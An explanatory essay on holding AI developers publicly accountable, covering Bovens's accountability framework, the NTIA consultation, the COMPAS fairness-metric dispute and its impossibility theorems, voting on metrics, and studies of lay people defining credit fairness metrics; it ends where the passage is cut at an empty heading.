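# Shared metrics and public accountability for AI developers

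## What it means to hold an AI developer publicly accountable

An organization is publicly accountable when it must explain its conduct to an outside body that acts for the public and can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Ministers are accountable in this way to parliaments, and public agencies to courts and audit offices. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are only partly accountable in this way. Their systems help banks decide who gets a loan and employers decide whom to interview, but legislators have only begun to settle who has the right to demand an explanation from the companies.

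A stakeholder in an AI system is anyone with an interest in it. The developer builds or trains the system, and the deployer uses it on or for other people; sometimes one organization does both. Affected people bear the consequences of the system's outputs, whether or not they use it. These groups often want different things measured. A bank that scores loan applicants cares how many borrowers default, while an applicant cares whether the bank turns away people who would have repaid.

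### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word "accountability" to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning that researchers could check against facts. In his definition, an actor, which may be a person or an organization, has a duty to explain and justify what it did to a forum, the body that receives the account. The forum can ask questions, including whether the information is adequate, and can pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences.

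Scholars disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that without a possible sanction, an organization merely supplies information and commits itself to nothing, though the forum need not actually impose one. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums work through publicity or a veto, and because the body that judges is often not the body that punishes. For example, an audit office usually cannot stop the waste it exposes, but parliament can read the audit and put pressure on the minister. An auditor of AI systems with no power to fine anyone can therefore still be part of an accountability relation if someone with power reads the findings.

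The definition also excludes publishing information and consulting the public. Publication is a precondition of accountability, but an actor that only publishes does not have to answer to any particular forum. Consultation is valuable too, but Bovens classes it separately because it informs a decision beforehand, whereas an account explains past conduct. In practice the two overlap, since an actor that expects hard questions will often change its plans in advance.

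Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on algorithmic systems, applies the idea to companies. In its account, the actors are developers or operators, the forums are regulators, and the public is a third party, with courts often settling disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) gives affected people a stronger position, arguing that someone harmed by blameworthy action almost always belongs to the forum and is entitled to demand an explanation. Bovens was doubtful about power, as distinct from entitlement, because citizens' panels and interest groups often cannot judge or sanction anyone. Whether a given panel amounts to a full accountability mechanism has to be determined case by case.

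### A credit-scoring example

Suppose a company builds a credit-scoring model and sells it to a bank. The company is the developer, and the bank is the deployer. A loan officer uses the model, and the applicant, who may never hear of it, is the affected person.

Suppose a bank uses a developer's AI model to score credit applicants. Transparency means the developer publishes the model's inputs, training data and error rates, which anyone may read but nobody has to answer for. Responsibility concerns whose choices or duties contributed to a result. For example, the developer may have trained the model on too few people with short credit histories, and the bank may then have set the cut-off score too high. An investigator could establish all this without either company facing consequences. Accountability begins when a regulator or court can require both companies to justify their choices, press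 them on their answers, and order a remedy if the answers are poor.

US law supplied some of this by 2024. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had made clear that the duty to give reasons for refusing credit also applies when algorithms are used. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, notes this duty but adds that people harmed by an AI system often cannot prove it or do not realize that a system was involved. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a plaintiff may have no way to discover how the system treated people in a similar position. The reasons given for one applicant's refusal do not provide that information.

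### Design, release and the many hands

An AI developer might have to answer for two kinds of decision. Design decisions cover the system's training data, its training objective, and the safeguards built into it. Deployment decisions cover whether to release the system, when, and to whom. A forum that examines only one kind can miss faults in the other, because a developer can release a well-designed model to the wrong customers, or train a model on bad data and release it cautiously.

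The developer that sells a credit model decides on its design and release, and the bank that deploys it decides where to use it. A bank that retrains the model on its own loans also makes a design decision. The NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) treats such a bank as a developer further down the chain.

Goodman presents good arguments for holding either developers or deployers accountable. Developers know things about a model that nobody else knows, and they are often best placed to manage its risks. But some risks appear only in use, and deployers may use a system for purposes its developer never intended. The companies and groups that wrote to the NTIA tended to assign responsibility to others in the supply chain. Salesforce, which sells general AI tools, argued that its customers decide how to use them and know the risk to the individual. Anthropic,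 which develops large models, warned that making developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted developers, providers and the firms that use AI to be jointly culpable. Goodman concludes that developers and deployers should share the duty to supply information, with developers telling deployers what a system is for and deployers reporting back what it actually does.

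So many people contribute to an organization's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame, which Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". Courts and regulators often get around this by treating the whole organization as one actor. That works within a single company, but it does not settle a dispute between two companies that each blame the other. In such a dispute, a forum needs evidence about the system itself.

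### Where measurement enters

Suppose the regulator asks the developer whether its model treats creditworthy applicants properly, and the developer replies that the model is highly accurate. The regulator has an explanation and no means of grading it. For that it needs a metric, a rule that turns observations of a system into a number or grade. One candidate is the share of good borrowers whom the model would refuse:

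*refusal rate = good borrowers the model would refuse ÷ all good borrowers*

To compute the rate, the regulator might run the model on a file of 10,000 old loans, of which borrowers repaid 9,000. If the model would have refused 720 of those 9,000, the rate is 8 percent. The fixed file and the scoring rule together make a benchmark, which can also be used to test a rival developer's model. Whether 8 percent is acceptable depends on a threshold, the value at which a system passes, fails or triggers some duty. Someone has to choose the threshold, because the calculation doesn't determine it. This model would fail at a threshold of 5 percent and pass at 10 percent.

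The benchmark also has a weakness. Everyone in the file once received a loan, so the figure carries no information about people whom earlier lenders turned away, who may have the most to complain about. This is a problem of validity, which is how far a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Using a different metric might also change the verdict, as happens with measures of fairness between groups. Bovens noticed something similar among public bodies, which answer to many forums at once, each with its own criteria. A banking supervisor and a civil-rights agency can reasonably disagree about the same lender. Agreeing on a metric will not end the disagreement, but it lets both of them see what it is about.

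A threshold can be based on computation rather than harm. Recent US laws and bills generally define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that crosses this threshold takes on duties before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous.

"Audit" is the loosest of these terms. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) told the NTIA that people in the field use "audit" and "impact assessment" without much agreement on what either involves. In finance, CITP (2023) explained, "audit" has a settled meaning: an independent, certified firm examines a company against standards written by another body. AI auditors have often had to work without such standards. It helps to distinguish compliance audits from adequacy assessments. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own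 published rules require, so a developer with weak rules can pass one every year. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether those rules and safeguards are good enough.

Bovens analyzes an accountability relation by asking who owes an account, to whom, about what and why. Where the account rests on measurements, there are also the practical questions of who sets the measure, who gathers the evidence, who sees it and who can act on it. The credit model shows how much the answers can vary.

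| | Developer publishes its own accuracy figure | Regulator orders an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | The developer | The regulator |
| Who gathers the evidence? | The developer | An auditor with access to the model |
| Who sees it? | Everyone | The regulator, and the public if the law provides for it |
| Who can act on it? | Customers, by going elsewhere | The regulator, by order or fine |

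A developer may publish a figure that reaches more readers than a regulator's test and still be answerable to no one. Outsiders cannot always fill this gap by running their own tests. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a cross-sector group of experts, warned in its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023) that the terms of use for AI products frequently include "no audit" clauses.

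### The NTIA consultation

The NTIA's inquiry provides the fullest early record of what stakeholders wanted. In April 2023 the agency asked the public 34 questions about holding AI companies to account and received more than 1,440 comments. According to Goodman, about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations. Of the organizations, roughly 48 percent were from industry, 37 percent were advocacy nonprofits, and 15 percent were academic or research bodies.

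The resulting March 2024 report described accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Documentation, disclosure and access to systems allow independent evaluations, which inform regulators, courts and buyers. Goodman states, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable."

Companies, researchers and civil society agreed to a surprising extent on the early links of that chain. Many commenters wanted scrutiny proportionate to risk, common standards so that evaluators could compare results, better documentation, and access for outside evaluators. More than 90 percent of the organizations stressed data protection and privacy. Commenters also widely approved of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Imbue, an AI company that had submitted a comment itself, analyzed the comments in *Where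 are the good policy ideas?* and counted 27 corporations and 32 nonprofits that mentioned NIST. It found every mention of the framework or a similar standard favorable. But the framework is voluntary, so a company could praise it without agreeing to any binding rules.

Not every corporation that mentioned "risk-based" rules supported them. Imbue found the phrase in the comments of 20 corporations and reported that it was the only one of them to oppose the idea. It objected that such rules rely on companies' internal assessments at the expense of individual rights and liability for harm. Goodman favored risk tiers, arguing that they keep obligations in proportion to what a system can do.

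Commenters openly disagreed about whether accountability should be mandatory. By Imbue's reading, companies and industry groups generally pushed for self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics insisted on enforceable legal standards. The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson wanted accountability to reward firms for finding and fixing errors ("find-and-fix") rather than punish them for finding errors ("find-and-fine"). The labor federation AFL-CIO asked for mandatory audits. Not all companies fit this pattern. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, before release. OpenAI, another large developer, favored voluntary commitments on testing but was also willing to consider required risk assessments before deployment.

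Others doubted the whole approach. Chilson and Rinehart, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, argued that markets already hold software makers to account effectively. This is plausible when the person harmed by a bad product is also its buyer. In the credit example, however, the bank is the customer, and a refused applicant has no purchase to withhold. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, by contrast, warned that rules relying mainly on audits, especially audits that companies run or pay for, would strengthen the largest firms and weaken regulators.

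The NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, and that government help supply the auditors, test data and computing power. It left liability largely to courts, agencies and legislatures, so who can act remained the least settled of the four questions. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy group, objected in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that the country should hire AI engineers rather than auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster.

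A consultation of this kind is a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to respond and organizations write at length. A comment's length is also a poor measure of how much evidence it contains. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law. The study counted citations but did not assess their quality. It also excluded 10,452 short submissions, about 80 percent of them from individuals, whose evidence may be their personal experience.

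Individuals had supplied most of the NTIA's comments too. Their most common objection, raised by about 47 percent of them, was that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. The agency acknowledged the concern but left it mostly to the patent and copyright offices, which already had their own inquiries under way.

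## Why a system can pass one reasonable metric and fail another

A system may do well on one sensible metric and badly on another, even when analysts compute both from the same records, so the choice of metric can determine whether it passes. The best-known example is a dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

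COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is software made by the company Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and COMPAS turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labeled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

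In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. It had obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. For the analysis in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction of it. They arrived at these counts:

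| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score. These were 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). White defendants benefited more often from the opposite mistake: 48 percent of white reoffenders had low scores, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

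Northpointe calculated how many of the people with higher scores went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's counts, 63 percent of Black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended (1,369 of 2,174), as did 59 percent of white defendants with such a score (505 of 854). Northpointe argued that this was the right test of bias and that COMPAS passed it.

Both sides did the arithmetic correctly, but they divided the same counts by different totals, which suit different questions. A defendant who is going to stay out of trouble wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, while a judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right.

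Critics also objected to ProPublica's cut-off, the score above which it treated someone as high risk. Some thought 4 was too low and preferred 7. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the data and found a large gap in error rates at both cut-offs. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious problem. ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its two-year dataset that raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts the share of high scores that proved correct, but it has little effect on the widely reported error rates of 45 and 23 percent.

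Neither side could observe crime itself, either. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people in the "did not reoffend" rows probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, both comparisons could mislead.

### The identity behind the dispute

Northpointe's result and ProPublica's result are connected by arithmetic. Say that a tool "flags" a person when it predicts that he or she will reoffend. Four quantities then describe how it performs on a group:

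- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- The false negative rate, *FNR*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

Northpointe compared PPVs, and ProPublica compared FPRs and FNRs.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN × (1 − FNR)* of them. The definition of PPV fixes the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags at *(1 − PPV)/PPV*, so multiplying the correct flags by that ratio gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the *(1 − p)N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. *N* cancels, leaving the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS figures:

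*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
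| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. This gap can arise without racial input or a programming error. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

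A designer can choose which quantity to leave unequal, but each choice has a drawback. Suppose the designer keeps PPV at 80 percent and lowers group A's false positive rate to 5 percent. The tool can then flag only 25 non-reoffenders in group A. To keep PPV at 80 percent, it can flag only 100 reoffenders, so it misses the other 400. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing false positive rates in this way for COMPAS would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Or the designer could accept error rates of 20 percent in both groups and let PPV vary. In group B the tool would then flag 160 reoffenders and 160 non-reoffenders, so half its flags would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A.

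Chouldechova thought it might be best, at least in some cases, to let PPV vary. One way to do this is to set a separate cut-off for each group, which can equalize error rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also notes. But then two people with the same score can receive different labels because they belong to different groups.

Which gap matters most depends on how officials use the score. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A would serve an average of 1.8 months more than those in group B, which is 12 months times the 15-percentage-point difference in false positive rates. If officials instead use the score to offer people help, a false positive may benefit the person flagged.

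### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores that express a probability. Calibration within groups means that in each group, for example, 30 percent of the people given a score of 30 percent reoffend. Balance for the positive class means that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

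The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of non-reoffenders. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. So in each group

*p = px + (1 − p)y*, which rearranges to *p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)*.

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The argument fails only for perfect prediction, when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

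Neither exception helps much. Nobody can predict crime or loan default perfectly, and when base rates are equal, one way to satisfy the theorem's conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds however the scores are assigned, including by people instead of software.

### Why a vote may not settle the choice

If mathematics cannot pick the metric, stakeholders might vote on it. Return to the lender from the credit example, and suppose there are three candidates:

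- *Calibration*: applicants with the same score repay equally often, whichever group they belong to.
- *Equal error rates*: the model refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group, and approves the same share of bad ones.
- *Equal approval rates*: the model approves the same share of applicants in each group.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports from earlier work that any two of these metrics conflict when base rates differ between groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) studies the conflict between the two metrics in its title. For example, suppose a model approves 80 percent of good borrowers and 20 percent of bad ones in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If 90 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other are good borrowers, the model fails statistical parity because it approves 74 percent of the first group and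 62 percent of the second.

Three groups of stakeholders might rank the metrics like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Calibration | Equal error rates | Equal approval rates |
| Applicants | Equal error rates | Equal approval rates | Calibration |
| Civil-rights groups | Equal approval rates | Calibration | Equal error rates |

Each ranking is reasonable. Lenders want scores they can use to price loans, and dislike approval rates because they ignore repayment. Applicants most fear being wrongly refused. The civil-rights groups rank error rates last because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

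With one vote per group, calibration beats equal error rates by two to one, equal error rates beat equal approval rates by two to one, and equal approval rates beat calibration by two to one. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, a chair who sets the order of the votes can produce any winner. If the first vote is between calibration and equal error rates, calibration wins it and then loses to equal approval rates. If the first vote is between equal error rates and equal approval rates, equal error rates win it and then lose to calibration.

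The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. Arrow considered every possible procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one and set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains in detail:

- The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
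- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. A points system that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second breaks the last condition, since a third option can affect how the other two compare. It also gives voters a reason to rank a strong rival last. In the example, it fails to pick a winner because each metric gets three points.

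Arrow's theorem applies when voters rank three or more metrics and provide no other information. A procedure in which people grade each metric can therefore avoid its result. The theorem does not establish which metric is fairest, or imply that most votes end in cycles. If lenders and applicants shared a ranking, for example, that ranking would win. Some political scientists have taken the theorem to mean that the will of the people is an illusion, while others reply that a fair procedure need not satisfy all five conditions.

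Voting works better when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles, and the middle voter's favorite wins. Thresholds often fit this pattern. If three groups want to cap the refusal rate for good borrowers at 4, 8 and 12 percent, the 8 percent cap should beat either of the others. Metrics have no such natural order, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting one.

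### Giving reasons for a metric

A vote takes people's preferences for metrics as given, but in *Measuring the right thing*, the philosophers Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue that people can instead justify a metric with reasons. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from a conception, which is a more specific interpretation of it. To justify a metric, people first ask what the concept is for in a given setting and choose the conception that best serves that purpose. They then identify what matters in that conception and find something measurable that tracks it.

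Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a bank deciding on loans. They apply the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of justice, on which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off, and look for the outcome that hurts poor applicants most. In simulations by other researchers, forcing approval rates to be equal across groups led banks to give disadvantaged groups loans they could not repay, and the harm from defaults sometimes outweighed the benefit of the extra lending. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that the bank should instead equalize the false positive rate, which in lending is the share of bad borrowers it approves.

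The same reasoning can lead to different metrics in other fields. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may be the worst error, which favors comparing false negative rates. On one view, car insurance exists to share the cost of bad luck among people who face similar risks, so people who pay equal premiums should have equal expected claims, whatever their group. Health insurance is often meant to share the risks themselves, so the natural measures are how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them.

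This method rules out some bad choices and shows which facts a choice depends on. Researchers can study, for example, whether defaults harm poor applicants more than refusals do. But the method moves part of the disagreement from metrics to conceptions of fairness. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that they adopt Rawls's view in their loan example largely because it is influential, and that rival conceptions of fair insurance can lead to different results. They expect such debates to remain difficult and suggest that assessors at least state which conception they used and why.

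With COMPAS, minimizing the most harmful error requires deciding whose harm counts. A false positive can keep someone who would have committed no crime in jail, and a false negative can leave a victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive. Rawls's conception gives priority to the worst-off, but both the defendant and the victim may be among them.

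### Reporting several metrics

Another response is to report all the plausible metrics and let readers judge, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only the flattering one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) takes this approach because a single figure can hide the trade-off. It reports gaps in selection rates and error rates for each of eight domains and, where possible, the loss in accuracy.

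A forum that receives a full table of metrics still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and so which of them matter most. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make this objection to "model cards", summary sheets that list a model's performance across groups. Combining the numbers into one overall score doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. A longer table also doesn't correct bad data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a hiring study from 2026 in which researchers rebalanced the data until the usual metrics indicated parity, but data from an audit study still revealed a disparity of about 10 percent.

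Using several metrics together is more useful when each has a tolerance. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) argues that the impossibility results matter less in practice than many researchers believed, because many models can satisfy all the criteria if the criteria are relaxed slightly. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that approximate fairness on all three conditions requires data close to one of the two exceptions, since how close the data must be depends on how much inequality people will tolerate.

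Based on ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, its PPV would have been about 70 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, a gap of about 11 points. In the example with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, equal error rates produced a gap of 30 points. A tolerance of 12 points would allow the first gap but not the second. Bell and colleagues' argument is therefore most persuasive where base rates are fairly close.

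### Agreeing for different reasons

People can also agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that people in legal disputes often settle on a particular result and a narrow explanation for it, leaving their deeper principles aside. For instance, a defense lawyer might support a cap on false positives to protect liberty, a county treasurer to save money on jails, and a police chief to keep the public's trust.

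People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on how to apply it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who disagree on much else can endorse phrases such as "equality under the law". Such phrases help them write a constitution, which they can then live under by agreeing on particular practices. Northpointe and ProPublica both accepted that a risk score should not be racially biased, but this did not bring them closer to a common metric.

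Sunstein's idea works best when different principles recommend the same rule. Where base rates differ, the principles often recommend different rules, and stakeholders have to compromise. Such agreements may also break down when circumstances change. If the county began using its score to assign places in drug treatment, the lawyer might stop objecting to false positives, while the treasurer might object to them more.

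### Four kinds of agreement

When stakeholders say they have agreed on how to measure a system, they may mean any of four things.

| Agreement on | Example for a credit model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A concept | The model should treat applicants fairly | What fairness requires |
| A metric | The gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused | How large a gap is acceptable |
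| A threshold | A gap of no more than 3 percentage points | Whether the data are sound, and what follows a failure |
| A procedure | A regulator chooses the metric after a hearing, publishes its reasons and reviews them every two years | Which metric and threshold will result |

People do not have to reach these agreements in order. Employers and civil-rights lawyers can disagree about what fairness means and still apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that supplies a metric and a threshold. Under this rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80 percent of the rate for the most-favored group counts as evidence of adverse impact.

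Stakeholders who cannot agree on a metric may still agree on a procedure for choosing one. The procedure has to specify who takes part, which options they consider and what happens if majority votes form a cycle, with each option losing to another, since the order of votes could otherwise decide the outcome. Experts could propose the metrics, or lay people could write them, as in some studies. Once the results are known, each side can favor the metric that gives the verdict it prefers, so a county buying a risk score would do better to fix the metric and the threshold before anyone knows how the score performs.

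## How affected people can help define and build a metric

Most people affected by an AI system can't read its code, but many can recognize a bad result. Someone who was refused a loan may know which parts of an application lenders misread, and a blind person knows what makes a cane usable. Researchers have tried to turn this knowledge into metrics, some by asking people to write the metric themselves and others by inferring it from people's ratings or choices.

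### Four levels of measurement

Deciding what to measure takes different knowledge from deciding how to measure it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate the two decisions in *Position*, using a four-level framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The paper's main example is a measure of how much a language model demeans social groups.

| Level | What it is | Example |
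|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to an idea | Everything anyone might mean by "demeaning text" |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition of what to count | The number of times a text likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
| Measurement instrument | The procedures and tools that produce the numbers | Guidelines for human annotators and a rule for adding up their counts |
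| Measurements | The results | Three occurrences in one output, none in the next |

Any measure of a contested idea leaves out some of its meanings. If nobody writes the definition down, the choice of what to leave out is hidden in guidelines and code that few people other than engineers can follow. An earlier paper by the same team, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), gives the example of hate speech. Some people define it as speech that promotes violence, and others as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A claim that a minority should lose the vote would count only under the second definition, because it attacks the group's standing without promoting violence. People can argue about which definition to adopt without knowing how a hate-speech detector works.

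StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, were built without this step. Both relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a broad definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one, and they may have disagreed.

Stakeholders often begin with a plain question. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a hypothetical publicly owned railway that wants an AI tool to screen job applicants. Its managers might ask whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills, a concern the paper labels "over-reliance". The railway would still have to define that term. It could, for instance, count how often recruiters accept a ranking that contains a deliberate error.

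### Tests of validity

An abstract concept has no answer key, so evaluators cannot simply check their measurements against the truth. Wallach and colleagues instead recommend seven tests of validity from the social sciences, each of which supplies a different type of evidence:

- *Face validity*: Do the definition and the results look reasonable? A colleague might notice that the definition of demeaning text omits common slurs.
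- *Content validity*: Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and does the instrument follow the definition? People with disabilities might point out that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning too.
- *Convergent validity*: Do the results resemble those of an established measure of the same or a similar concept?
- *Discriminant validity*: Do the results differ from measures of other concepts, such as text that is merely hostile?
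- *Hypothesis validity*: Do the results support what people already know, for example that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints?
- *Predictive validity*: Do the results predict related facts, such as whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups?
- *Consequential validity*: What happens when people use the measure? A filter based on it might block a disabled user who wants help writing about personal experience.

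Anyone can judge face validity, and affected people are especially well placed to judge the content of a definition. The tests have no pass mark, but Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, and new tests whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

### Lay people writing credit metrics

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, studied whether people with no AI training could turn a concern about fairness into a working metric. They recruited 18 members of the public, 12 of whom had been approved for a loan before. The participants assessed a model that labels people as good or bad credit risks. The researchers had trained it on a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit records, and it was right 76 percent of the time.

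Each session lasted about 95 minutes. Participants first described fairness in their own words, and the researchers explained eight existing metrics using illustrated cards. Participants then built their own criteria in a software tool. They could apply an existing metric, combine several, write a new formula or set rules for which features the model may use. They also chose a threshold, the most unfairness they would accept, and immediately saw whether the model passed. When the tool did not support an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot.

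The participant labeled P6 worried that a history of bias against women might have found its way into the model. P6 was willing to let the model see an applicant's gender, but said that for two identical people there "shouldn't be any prediction difference if it's just based on gender". In the tool, this became a criterion with two conditions, both of which the model had to meet:

- Changing the gender on an application does not change the prediction.
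- *P(predicted good credit | female) = P(predicted good credit | male)*

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side of the equation is the share of women the model labels good risks. Suppose the model labels 42 of 60 women and 112 of 140 men good risks. The shares are 70 and 80 percent, a gap of 10 percentage points. The model would fail this condition at a threshold of 5 points and pass at 15. Most participants chose thresholds between 0 and 20 percent.

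P6's sentence expresses only the first condition. A model that ignores gender meets it automatically but can still label fewer women good risks, perhaps because women in the data have shorter credit histories. The equation may capture P6's worry about historical bias, or P6 may have adopted it because it was on one of the cards. Luo and colleagues told participants the cards were only illustrations, and pilot feedback suggested the cards did not influence the criteria. But every participant saw them, so the study cannot rule out this influence.

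Translating a participant's idea into a formula can also introduce mistakes. Another participant, P7, wanted foreign workers and other applicants to have the same chance of a wrongly favorable prediction on short loans. The paper describes these as loans of up to one year, but its formula includes loans of up to two years, because it covers durations from 0 to 24 and the dataset records duration in months.

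The participants produced 47 criteria:

| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied an existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| Wrote a new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Set rules for how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

The largest group, with 18 criteria, concerned how the model reaches its decisions, which the usual fairness metrics don't measure. Ten of these criteria excluded certain features. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Participants also wanted to protect people whom discrimination law may not cover. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 applied it to features that aren't legally protected, such as unskilled work.

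The six "new" metrics were only partly new, because three used the false negative rate, which experts know well but the researchers had not shown to participants. Still, participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts afterward and reported a fairly low workload. This is good evidence that lay people can do this work with help. Each participant worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether they can agree.

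### Inferring weights from choices

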